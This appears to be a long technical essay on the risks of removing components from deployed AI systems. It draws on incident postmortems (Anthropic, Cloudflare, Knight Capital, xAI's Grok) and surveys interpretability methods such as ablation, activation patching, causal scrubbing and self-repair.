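Removing a component may make the system's answers somewhat worse without causing an obvious failure. Tests often cannot distinguish this loss from chance. If a model passes 70% of 500 test tasks, the standard error of that score is about two percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such runs is about three, so a real three-point drop would look like ordinary variation. A team would need about 1,900 tasks per run for a three-point drop to equal two standard errors, although comparing the two versions task by task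 usually lowers that number. Average scores also obscure faults that affect few requests or damage only a few tokens.

A component can also protect against rare events, in which case removing it may change nothing that anyone measures until such an event occurs.

Finally, removal can harm an undeclared consumer, which is a system that uses the component's output without the owners knowing. The owners' tests will almost certainly miss this harm because they cover only the owners' own system. For signals that other models depend on, Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old version until the new one has been fully checked. This makes a change easier to undo, but the copy can become outdated and the team has to maintain two versions.

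One incident can involve more than one of these harms. In November 2025 Cloudflare, a company whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, changed the permissions on a database. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the database then wrote multiple entries into a file of input features for the company's bot-detection system, doubling the file's size. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, queries for those features had previously reached only one database, which contained 60 of them. The larger file crashed the bot-detection system, which took down the layer that handles customers' traffic. The old permissions had in effect been limiting the size of another system's input, which one would not guess from reading a list of permissions.

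### A workaround that hid a second fault

In August 2025 Anthropic removed a few lines of serving code, and some of its Claude models got worse. This happened even though its engineers knew why the lines were there and had just fixed the fault that made them necessary.

The lines concerned sampling, the step in which software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks at random, but for Claude it picks only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in December 2024 engineers discovered that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning,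 and added a workaround for that case.

The cause was rounding. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, saves time by running some operations in 32 bits. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4005 and 0.4010, a 32-bit operation ranks the second one higher, but in 16 bits both round to about 0.4004 and tie. When operations produced different rankings in this way, the most probable token could drop out altogether.

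By August 2025 the engineers had a short program that reproduced the problem. They rewrote the sampling code to fix the rounding, deployed the new version on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates), and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in an operation called approximate top-k that the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. By design, this operation may make mistakes about the least probable tokens, which hardly matter. The bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and could make it drop the most probable token, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). If a token with a probability of 90% is dropped, the software has to choose among tokens whose probabilities total only 10%.

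Anthropic confirmed the damage in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September, nine or ten days after deployment. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems that fitted the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic does not say what share of requests the bug affected, and nobody can infer the size of the harm from the number of complaints, because two unrelated faults were degrading Claude in the same weeks. One of them, a routing error, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour.

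The engineers could easily undo the change, but first they had to discover that it was causing a problem. Their evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Privacy controls limited which conversations the engineers could read.

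The engineers correctly understood why they had added the workaround and what had caused the original fault, but they didn't know everything it was doing in August 2025. Their knowledge of the approximate operation was also out of date. Anthropic had used it because the exact version was once too slow, and engineers learned only during the investigation that this had changed. They switched to the exact version and accepted a minor loss of speed.

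### Cleared reasoning and a length limit

In April 2026 Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to changes in Claude Code, its coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, two of which are relevant to removal.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so on later turns the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that would discard older reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. By then the servers no longer hold a processed copy of the conversation and must process it again, so a shorter conversation is faster and cheaper to resume.

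Because of a bug, the software kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model continued with less and less record of why it was doing what it did, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Discarding the reasoning also prevented the servers from reusing their processed copies, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

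The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a condition that is easy to leave out of a test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code with the related repositories as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

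This episode is good evidence that repeatedly clearing a session's reasoning does harm. It doesn't show whether the single clearing Anthropic intended would have been harmless, because clearing the reasoning once might also harm a session, only less noticeably.

The other change added a harmful line to the prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with the model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the line in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April and attributes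 the damage to its combination with other prompt changes.

A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many is weak evidence by itself. If a team runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The drop appeared in both models, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Anthropic also did not have to be certain, because deleting a four-day-old line had little downside. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the prompt, and to apply instructions written for one model only to that model.

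In this case, engineers both found and repaired the harm by removing the line. If the line had been three years old and its author had left, a strict rule against removing anything unexplained would have kept them from removing it.

### Chesterton's fence

The best-known argument against removing something before knowing its purpose comes from G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929). Chesterton imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may let him destroy the fence once he can say what it is for. Chesterton argues that fences do not grow by themselves, so somebody must have thought this one would do some good. He does not object to removing a fence whose purpose was bad or has lapsed, as long as the reformer knows what that purpose was.

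Applied to a deployed AI system, the argument goes roughly like this:

Premise 1: A component that has persisted in a working system probably does something.

Premise 2: If nobody knows what it does, nobody can put a limit on the harm from removing it.

Premise 3: That possible harm outweighs the cost of leaving the component in place.

Conclusion: Nobody should remove a component before finding out what it does.

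Premise 1 fits prompt lines fairly well, since somebody typed each of them for a reason. It fits weights less well, because nobody chose them individually. Training with weight decay can give a weight a reason to be there, since it shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, but without it useless weights can survive. Engineers also leave many unused parts in place. Sculley and colleagues describe surplus input features, as well as experiments that teams build into production code as optional branches, try once and then abandon, so that often only a small subset of the branches is in use. Chakrabarti's experiment suggests that most lines in a long context file may also have no effect.

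One reply is that a component can have no effect on any input tried so far and still matter on others. The old product numbers in Sculley's retail example looked redundant until someone stopped supplying them. A model can also learn to give a token much attention whatever the token's meaning. Such a token, called an attention sink, looks like waste but may not be. A second reply is that small risks add up. Suppose each of the 39 instructions in the median context file has only a 5% chance of mattering, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one matters is then 1 − 0.95³⁹, or about 86%. Premise 1 can therefore be false of a typical line even though deleting the whole file would probably break something. But deleting a single line would be harmless 95% of the time, which counts against the premise when an engineer wants to delete only one.

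### Whether tests can replace understanding

Programmers have a standard answer to premise 2. They delete a source file from a separate copy of the code, rebuild the program and run the tests. If the tests pass, nothing that they cover depends on the file, and nobody has to find out why it existed. Biologists do something similar when they delete a gene in rats and observe what goes wrong.

Test results are only as reliable as the tests, which people choose with certain failures in mind. An old test can also be as hard to explain as the code it checks. Anthropic's length limit passed weeks of testing because engineers did not run the evaluation that later showed a drop. Its change to clear stored reasoning passed reviews and tests because few of them involved a session left idle for an hour. Neither failure was due to obvious carelessness.

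However, an operator can limit harm without tests by using staged removal. If the operator removes a component for 1% of requests for one day, the removal can spoil at most 1% of that day's answers, whatever the component does, because the change reaches no other requests. So premise 2 is false as it stands, at least where each request is separate and a bad answer does no further damage. It is much more plausible for a system whose actions have effects that spread or cannot be undone.

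Knowing a component's purpose also does not guarantee that removing it is safe. Anthropic's engineers understood why the sampling workaround existed before they removed it, as Chesterton asks. The removal still did harm, because the workaround had acquired an unintended effect that was not apparent from its history.

### The cost of keeping what nobody understands

According to Premise 3, leaving a component alone is the easy and safe choice. The usual counterexample is Knight Capital, an American stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of code it had stopped using in 2003.

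The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the SEC, the American markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. The old code, called Power Peg, sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one, and a counter stopped it when the larger order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it began replacing Power Peg with code for a new trading programme, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

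When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it. Knight's system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. That morning another system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Engineers then tried to stop the trading by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also had the old code, so orders began to start Power Peg there too.

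Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to pay $12 million, as the SEC (2013) announced.

Sculley and colleagues use the Power Peg case as a warning about obsolete code, and they are largely right. Power Peg did no harm for nine years, but it became more dangerous as engineers changed the program around it without testing Power Peg itself. One risk of keeping an idle component is therefore that a later change will reactivate it in a broken state.

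A defender of Chesterton can answer that the loss began with a removal. Knight tried to delete Power Peg, did it incompletely, and made things worse with a second removal under pressure. The code was also less of a mystery than a neuron is. Staff knew its name, knew it was obsolete and had planned to replace it, but they had not found out what it would do if something started it after the 2005 change. The SEC concluded that a test in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter, and that a simple second check in 2012 could have averted the event. Knight would have learned more about its system from both measures, and neither required it to keep the code.

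In a similar case in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's statement, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code had brought a set of retired instructions back into use for 16 hours. Staff removed lines experimentally to find the ones responsible. One of these lines instructed Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which could lead Grok to echo an extremist's post. This is xAI's account of its own failure, and outsiders cannot check the experiments. If it is accurate, xAI had created the risk by retiring those instructions without deleting them.

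Keeping a component can also hide faults elsewhere. Anthropic's engineers had no reason to look for the bug in approximate top-k while their workaround was in place. The workaround protected users during those months, but nobody knew it was doing so, and any later rewrite could have removed that protection. Premise 3 is therefore true of some components and false of others, and finding out which requires comparing the harm from removing a component with the harm from keeping it.

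### The form of the argument that survives

Operators also cannot follow the strict conclusion for learned components. When they move to a new model, they replace every weight at once, and nobody knows what most of the old weights did. They accept this because they can test the new model as a whole and go back to the old one if they still have it.

A weaker but defensible rule is that before removing a component, engineers should either learn enough about its present effects to limit the possible harm, or arrange the removal so that they would notice harm early and could reverse it. How much they need to learn depends on the stakes. For a line about tone in a chatbot's prompt, a few tests and a saved copy may be enough. They need to know much more about code that places trades, because an hour of mistakes can be ruinous and restoring the code does not cancel the trades. The rule also applies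 to keeping a component. If something could still activate an obsolete part, engineers should test it or delete it completely.

Engineers can often put an upper limit on the harm from removing a component, even before they know what it does, by looking at the system around it. Removing an unexplained prompt line can do less damage in a system that drafts letters for a clerk to check than in one that sends payments, whatever the line is for. But this limit is only as reliable as the engineer's list of who uses the output, and that list leaves out undeclared consumers.

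## What an ablation measures

To learn more than an upper limit on the harm, an engineer can run an ablation, which means disabling the component in a copy of the model and seeing what changes. Nobody relies on the copy, so the engineer can break it as often as necessary. The decision to remove the component from the live system also depends on things the engineer can't learn from the copy, such as who uses the output and how quickly staff could put the component back.

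An ablation can also give a misleading picture of how the model itself would behave after a removal, because it keeps everything else fixed, whereas an operator may retrain the model. In the courier example, a model retrained without the wet-weather flag could learn to use the rain gauge instead. The old weights ignored the gauge, so ablating the flag without retraining would leave the model with no information about the weather.

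Removing a component also leaves something in its place. When an engineer stops supplying an input feature, the software may fill the gap with a zero, a default or the last known value, and the model may respond differently to each. An ablation predicts the effect of the removal well only if it uses the same replacement.

Inspecting a model's activations may be a poor substitute for running an experiment. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested explanations of them by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. Those experiments changed prompts rather than components, so they did not test how reliable ablation is.

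### Four stand-ins for one output

Suppose a model judges whether statements are true. One component outputs 3 on every true statement, such as "Paris is in France", and 1 on its false partner, "Paris is in Spain". Half of the test statements are true, so the mean output is 2. The behaviour B is the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false", and the rest of the model contributes −2 to it:

B = c − 2

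The intact model therefore has B = 1 on a true statement and B = −1 on a false one. If "true" and "false" are the only possible answers, the probability of "true" is 73% on the true statement and 27% on the false one.

Let c(x) be the component's output on input x, and let B(x; c ← v) be the behaviour when v replaces that output. The usual methods differ only in what they choose for v:

zero ablation: B(x; c ← 0)

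mean ablation: B(x; c ← average of c over the test inputs)

resample ablation: B(x; c ← c(r)), where r is a test input picked at random

activation patching: B(x; c ← c(p)), where p is a partner chosen to differ from x in one respect

On a true statement they give these results:

| Method | Stand-in for 3 | Amount taken away | B afterwards | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
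| Mean ablation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Resample ablation | 3 or 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 or −1 | 73% or 27% |
| Patching from the false partner | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |

The output of 3 is the sum of a constant 2, which the component supplies for every statement, and an extra 1 that marks this statement as true. Zeroing removes both. Averaging removes the mark and keeps the constant. Patching replaces the mark with its opposite. The effect of "removing the component" therefore depends on which value replaces its output.

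An engineer who had run only the mean ablation would expect removing the component to leave the model undecided. But if the removal leaves a zero in the component's place, the model will classify every statement as false with 88% confidence. The engineer could avoid this by replacing the component with a constant 2.

The stand-ins other than zero also depend on the test inputs. With nine true statements for every false one, the mean is 2.8, so mean ablation removes only 0.2 on a true statement. If all the test statements are true, averaging and resampling both put back the original 3, and the component appears to do nothing.

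### States the network never meets

Training adjusts the later parts of a network to the values that the earlier parts actually produce. In the example those values are 1 and 3, so nothing in training prepared the later parts for 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to these experiments, points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. For an input feature, zero may have a meaning, but not the intended one of "missing". For example, if an account's age is set to zero, a fraud model receives the value for an account opened today, not for one whose age is unknown.

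*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage an ablation can do. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat one input as another, such as an old account as a new one. It can also produce a contradiction, such as an account opened today with five years of purchases. The model may never have processed that combination, so its response may be close to arbitrary. An ablation that spoofs the model will therefore overstate how much the model needed the removed information.

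A mean can cause the same problem as a zero. If a component outputs only 1 or 3, and a later neuron fires only at values in between, replacing the output with its mean of 2 will make the neuron fire, although no real input would. Researchers have not settled on one practice. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites projects that used zeros, others that used means, and an argument that both take the model too far from activations that could really occur. Resampling avoids this for the component taken alone, because it substitutes the component's real output on another input, but that output may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from the current input.

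Li and Janson's remedy is to look for the least harmful constant:

a* = the value v that minimises the average of L(x, v)

L(x, v) measures how far the model's predictions on x depart from the intact model's when v replaces the component's output. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds a*. A constant can't carry information about the input, so the deletion is complete, and choosing the best constant minimizes the spoofing.

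No other uninformative stand-in does less damage than the best constant, a*. Any stand-in that is independent of the input is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The average damage from a random choice is an average of the damage from each constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful one. In the example with equal numbers of true and false statements, a* is 2, the same as the mean. If the neuron that fires between 1 and 3 did enough damage, the search for a* would move away from 2.

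Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component came from the zero value itself rather than from the lost information.

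The order of importance also changes with the type of ablation. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one produced by patches from partner sentences with different names, which they consider the best of the earlier measures. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This is good evidence only if the patching measure is good, and Li and Janson note that a partner sentence can leak useful information because it shares most of its words with the original.

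The choice of ablation method can change how good earlier research looks. Researchers had worked out by hand a circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, for the sentences about Mary and John. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size found by a search had 29% less error than the manual one. With the other methods, searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error, which would make the manual work look poor.

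If the live system will contain a zero after the component is removed, zero ablation forecasts the effect on users better than optimal ablation, which uses the least harmful constant. Users will get the wrong answers whether deletion or spoofing causes them. Optimal ablation measures how much the model depends on the component's information. Leaving a* in the component's place may also be a gentler way to remove it, but a* suits the inputs the engineer used to find it and could do harm on others.

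### Necessity and sufficiency

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes activation patching as the main technique for experiments of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one of its activations with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for each component shows where the model handles the landmark.

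What the map shows depends on the partner prompt. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the parts that handle language. Changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact to recall. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation in most situations because patching gives this control.

The same control is a weakness for someone planning a removal. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that makes the model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts. Removing the component would still eliminate that effect. In the numerical example, patching cannot reveal the constant 2.

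Patching can run in either direction. Noising tests necessity by putting an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt. If the behaviour fails, the model needed the original activation. Denoising tests sufficiency by putting an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt. If the behaviour returns, that activation was enough to restore it. The two tests can give conflicting results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with simple logic gates.

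Suppose two components, A and B, both output 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and the model answers "true" only if both outputs exceed 2. On a true statement, changing either output to 1 makes the model answer "false", so the necessity test finds both components. On a false statement, raising only one output to 3 leaves the answer "false" because the other is still 1. Someone who ran only the sufficiency test would conclude that neither component mattered.

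If the model answers "true" when either A or B exceeds 2, the results reverse. Raising either component on a false statement changes the answer, so the sufficiency test finds both. Lowering one on a true statement doesn't change the answer, because the other still exceeds 2. Removal is dangerous in this case because each component looks unnecessary until both are gone, as with the courier's gauge and flag. Networks can contain this kind of redundancy without anyone having designed it. In one form of self-repair, some components become active only after another has failed.

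A positive result for sufficiency is also easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron uses both words to produce "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back, although the model normally needs the head as well, because the restored output came from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". "Sufficient" therefore means sufficient given correct values from everything earlier, so the engineer could not delete the head and still get the answer from the neuron.

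How the researcher corrupts the prompt also affects the result. Li and Janson hid the subject of factual prompts, such as the Eiffel Tower, from GPT-2 XL, then restored groups of layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. When they hid the subject with random noise, the usual method, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. When they used an optimal constant, the peak rose to 42.6%. The average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%, so noise had spread the measured effect over layers that apparently contribute little.

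None of these tests shows how a component's effect reaches the answer. Component A may influence the answer only through component B, or it may influence the answer directly while B amplifies A's output. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, though deleting B would eliminate A's effect in the first and only weaken it in the second. Path patching distinguishes the two by sending A's changed output to only one chosen later component, while all other components receive the original.

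### How the metric changes the verdict

An ablation needs a measure of behaviour, and two reasonable measures can rank the same interventions differently. One measure is how far the logit difference moves away from the right answer, averaged over true and false statements. In the numerical example, zeroing moves it 3 away on true statements but 1 toward the right answer on false ones, because a model that calls everything false is more confident when it happens to be right. The average shift away from the right answer is therefore 1 for zeroing, compared with 1 for averaging and 2 for swapping, so swapping looks worst by this measure.

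The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model gives a different order. Zeroing has the highest divergence at 0.54, followed by swapping at 0.46 and averaging at 0.11. The divergence rises with any change in the predictions, including a change towards the right answer, whereas in the logit difference, gains on some statements cancel losses on others.

Probabilities can mislead because the same contribution from a component can change them by very different amounts. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73% if the difference was −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it was 4. Accuracy is cruder still, since it registers the first change and misses the second. When Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 Medium layer by layer on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, while a modest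 rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produced a jump in probability, so a researcher looking for the decisive layer could have named either.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can make a damaging patch look successful. Suppose the difference is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the altered one. A patch that damages the model so badly that it gives both answers equal probability brings the difference to 0, and so seems to have restored half of the behaviour. They suggest checking each answer's logit separately and comparing several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

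Components that work against the measured behaviour are harder to account for. Ablating the copy suppression head L10H7, for example, improves the score on the sentences about Mary and John. A researcher could seem to explain all of the model's performance after finding half of the helpful components and leaving out every opposing one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. The divergence helps because it counts an improvement as a change, but it also counts irrelevant changes.

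For an engineer deciding whether to remove a component, the main metric should be the one that matters to users, such as the share of refunds handled correctly. It's also worth recording the divergence between the system's predictions with and without the component. If a removal doesn't change the score but shifts the predictions a lot, the component is doing something the score doesn't measure.

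### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a flawless test of necessity may reveal very little about function. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed this on the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. A nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. Jonas and Kording used a transistor-level simulation of the chip and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. After each change they tried to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and counted a failure if the console never drew the first frame.

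Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. Disabling almost any of the others, nearly half of the chip, made no difference. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game fails without one of them because its code needs that operation to start. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to describe a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs as a Donkey Kong transistor. The list of necessary transistors would probably be different for a fourth game.

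The choices described above affect this experiment too. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. Leaving it permanently off would have been just as natural and might have produced a different list. Their metric was also coarse, since it would have counted a transistor as unnecessary even if losing it scrambled the score ten minutes into a game.

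Jonas and Kording were writing about neuroscience, and a neural network usually has far more redundancy than a microprocessor, so fewer of its parts should be necessary for anything. But that redundancy weakens the inference from necessity to function. Their results do support a narrow forecast. If a chip only had to draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, an engineer could consult the list and disable a transistor that the game didn't need. For any other program, the engineer would need to know what the transistor does.

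"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests two ways the experiment could have taught more. The experimenters could have made the chip's code repeat a single operation, such as addition, so that each failure was easier to interpret. They could also have started with a theory, because someone who already suspects that a processor contains adders can look for one.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

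Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research (*Causal Scrubbing*, 2022), tests such a theory on a neural network. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each one. If the hypothesis is right, many activations should be interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them all at once and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

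Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs "yes" if either of the first two exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C is irrelevant, and a later part D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. On the input (5, 6, 7), the method may replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. It may take B's output from any input whose second number exceeds 3, and C's from any input at all. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "yes".

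The score compares the loss after swapping with two reference points:

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_swapped) / (L_shuffled − L_intact)

L_intact is the network's normal loss, L_swapped is its loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled so they no longer match the inputs.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its researchers had already worked out which heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets and which head checks the nesting. Two partial versions of their account recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the full version recovered 72%. They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, these heads lead the model to predict "B" after a new "A". The simple version of this account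 recovered only 35%. After revisions, which included letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, it recovered 86%.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. Some revisions to the induction account let information travel by more routes, which also left less to swap. A few months later, one author admitted misjudging how to read the scores and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In the same comment, the author suggested judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails.

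Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis that leaves out an opposing component may also score too well, for the same reason that ablating L10H7 seems to help.

Causal abstraction is in one way a more demanding test of a hypothesis than causal scrubbing, which makes swaps that should change nothing. In causal abstraction, the researcher also makes swaps that should change the answer, performs the same swaps in the diagram, and checks that the network's new answer matches the diagram's. On the input (1, 2, 9), the network should output "no". If A's output is replaced with its output on (5, 0, 0), the diagram gives "yes", and so should the network. Geiger (2025) extends this into a general theory in which activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing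 are special cases, and in which a hypothesis can be partly faithful to a network instead of simply right or wrong.

Someone still has to think of the hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss a structure that is there. For an opaque component in a large model, thinking of the right hypothesis may take most of the effort.

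Working out a network's internal steps can be worth the effort when we want to predict what removing a part would do, because an explanation that only reproduces the network's answers is not enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls matching the answers behavioural faithfulness, and matching the internal steps explanatory faithfulness. For example, a network could decide whether either of two numbers exceeds 3 by checking each separately, or by finding the larger one and checking that. Both methods always give the same answer. But disabling one of the separate checks still lets the network check the other number, while disabling the part that finds the larger number stops it from checking either.

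## Why other components can hide the effect of a removal

When an engineer ablates one component, later components receive different inputs, and some of them may change their own contributions in ways that partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It can make the ablation's measured effect very small even when the component normally contributes a lot to the output.

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to a logit without passing through any later component. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right next word. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has supplied the missing 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount as

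self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Plain redundancy can also hide the effect of a removal, without any other component changing. Suppose two heads each add 2 logits to the right word's lead over its nearest rival, for a total lead of 4. Removing one head cuts the lead by the full 2 logits it contributed, but the model still gives the right answer. In self-repair, other components compensate, so the lead falls by less than the removed head contributed. An engineer who records only whether answers are right cannot distinguish redundancy from self-repair.

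Normalisation can also look like repair. Just before the final projection, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's own size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows, although no other component has taken over the head's work. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

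change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right word had a logit of 15 before the removal, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. But rescaling also raises the logits of rival words. A rival that had a logit of 14, and that the head did not affect, now has 14.28. The right word's lead falls from 1 to 0.51, compared with 0.5 without rescaling. A researcher who measures one logit will therefore find much more repair from normalisation than one who measures the difference between two.

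### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about Mary and John. Attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers knocked these out, other heads that do not normally copy the name started copying it. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

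McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they tested on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most layers and prompts, ablating a whole attention layer did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would cause, even though later layers also lost information they might have used. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the leading answer, also pushed it down less. The researchers note that this repair is usually incomplete.

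DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to manage without them. Dropout therefore can't explain the model's self-repair, and researchers still disagree about what does.

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used a million tokens of ordinary text, so their tests were closer to the conditions of a deployed model. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in the later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Even for the same head, the compensation from the rest of the network ranged from none to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without the head.

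Rushing and Nanda attributed possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation. In one small model, replacing the output of a last-layer head with zero sometimes raised the right word's logit, even though the head had been helping that word. No attention head or MLP came after this head, so only the normalisation's rescaling could have caused the rise. They traced another part of the repair to a few neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. These neurons cancel less after an ablation, though the neurons involved differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

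### Ablations as doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some later components respond to an earlier one all the time, and that an ablation only changes the signal they respond to. On this account, no component reacts to damage, and the results look noisy because the usual ablation methods change that signal by a different amount on each prompt.

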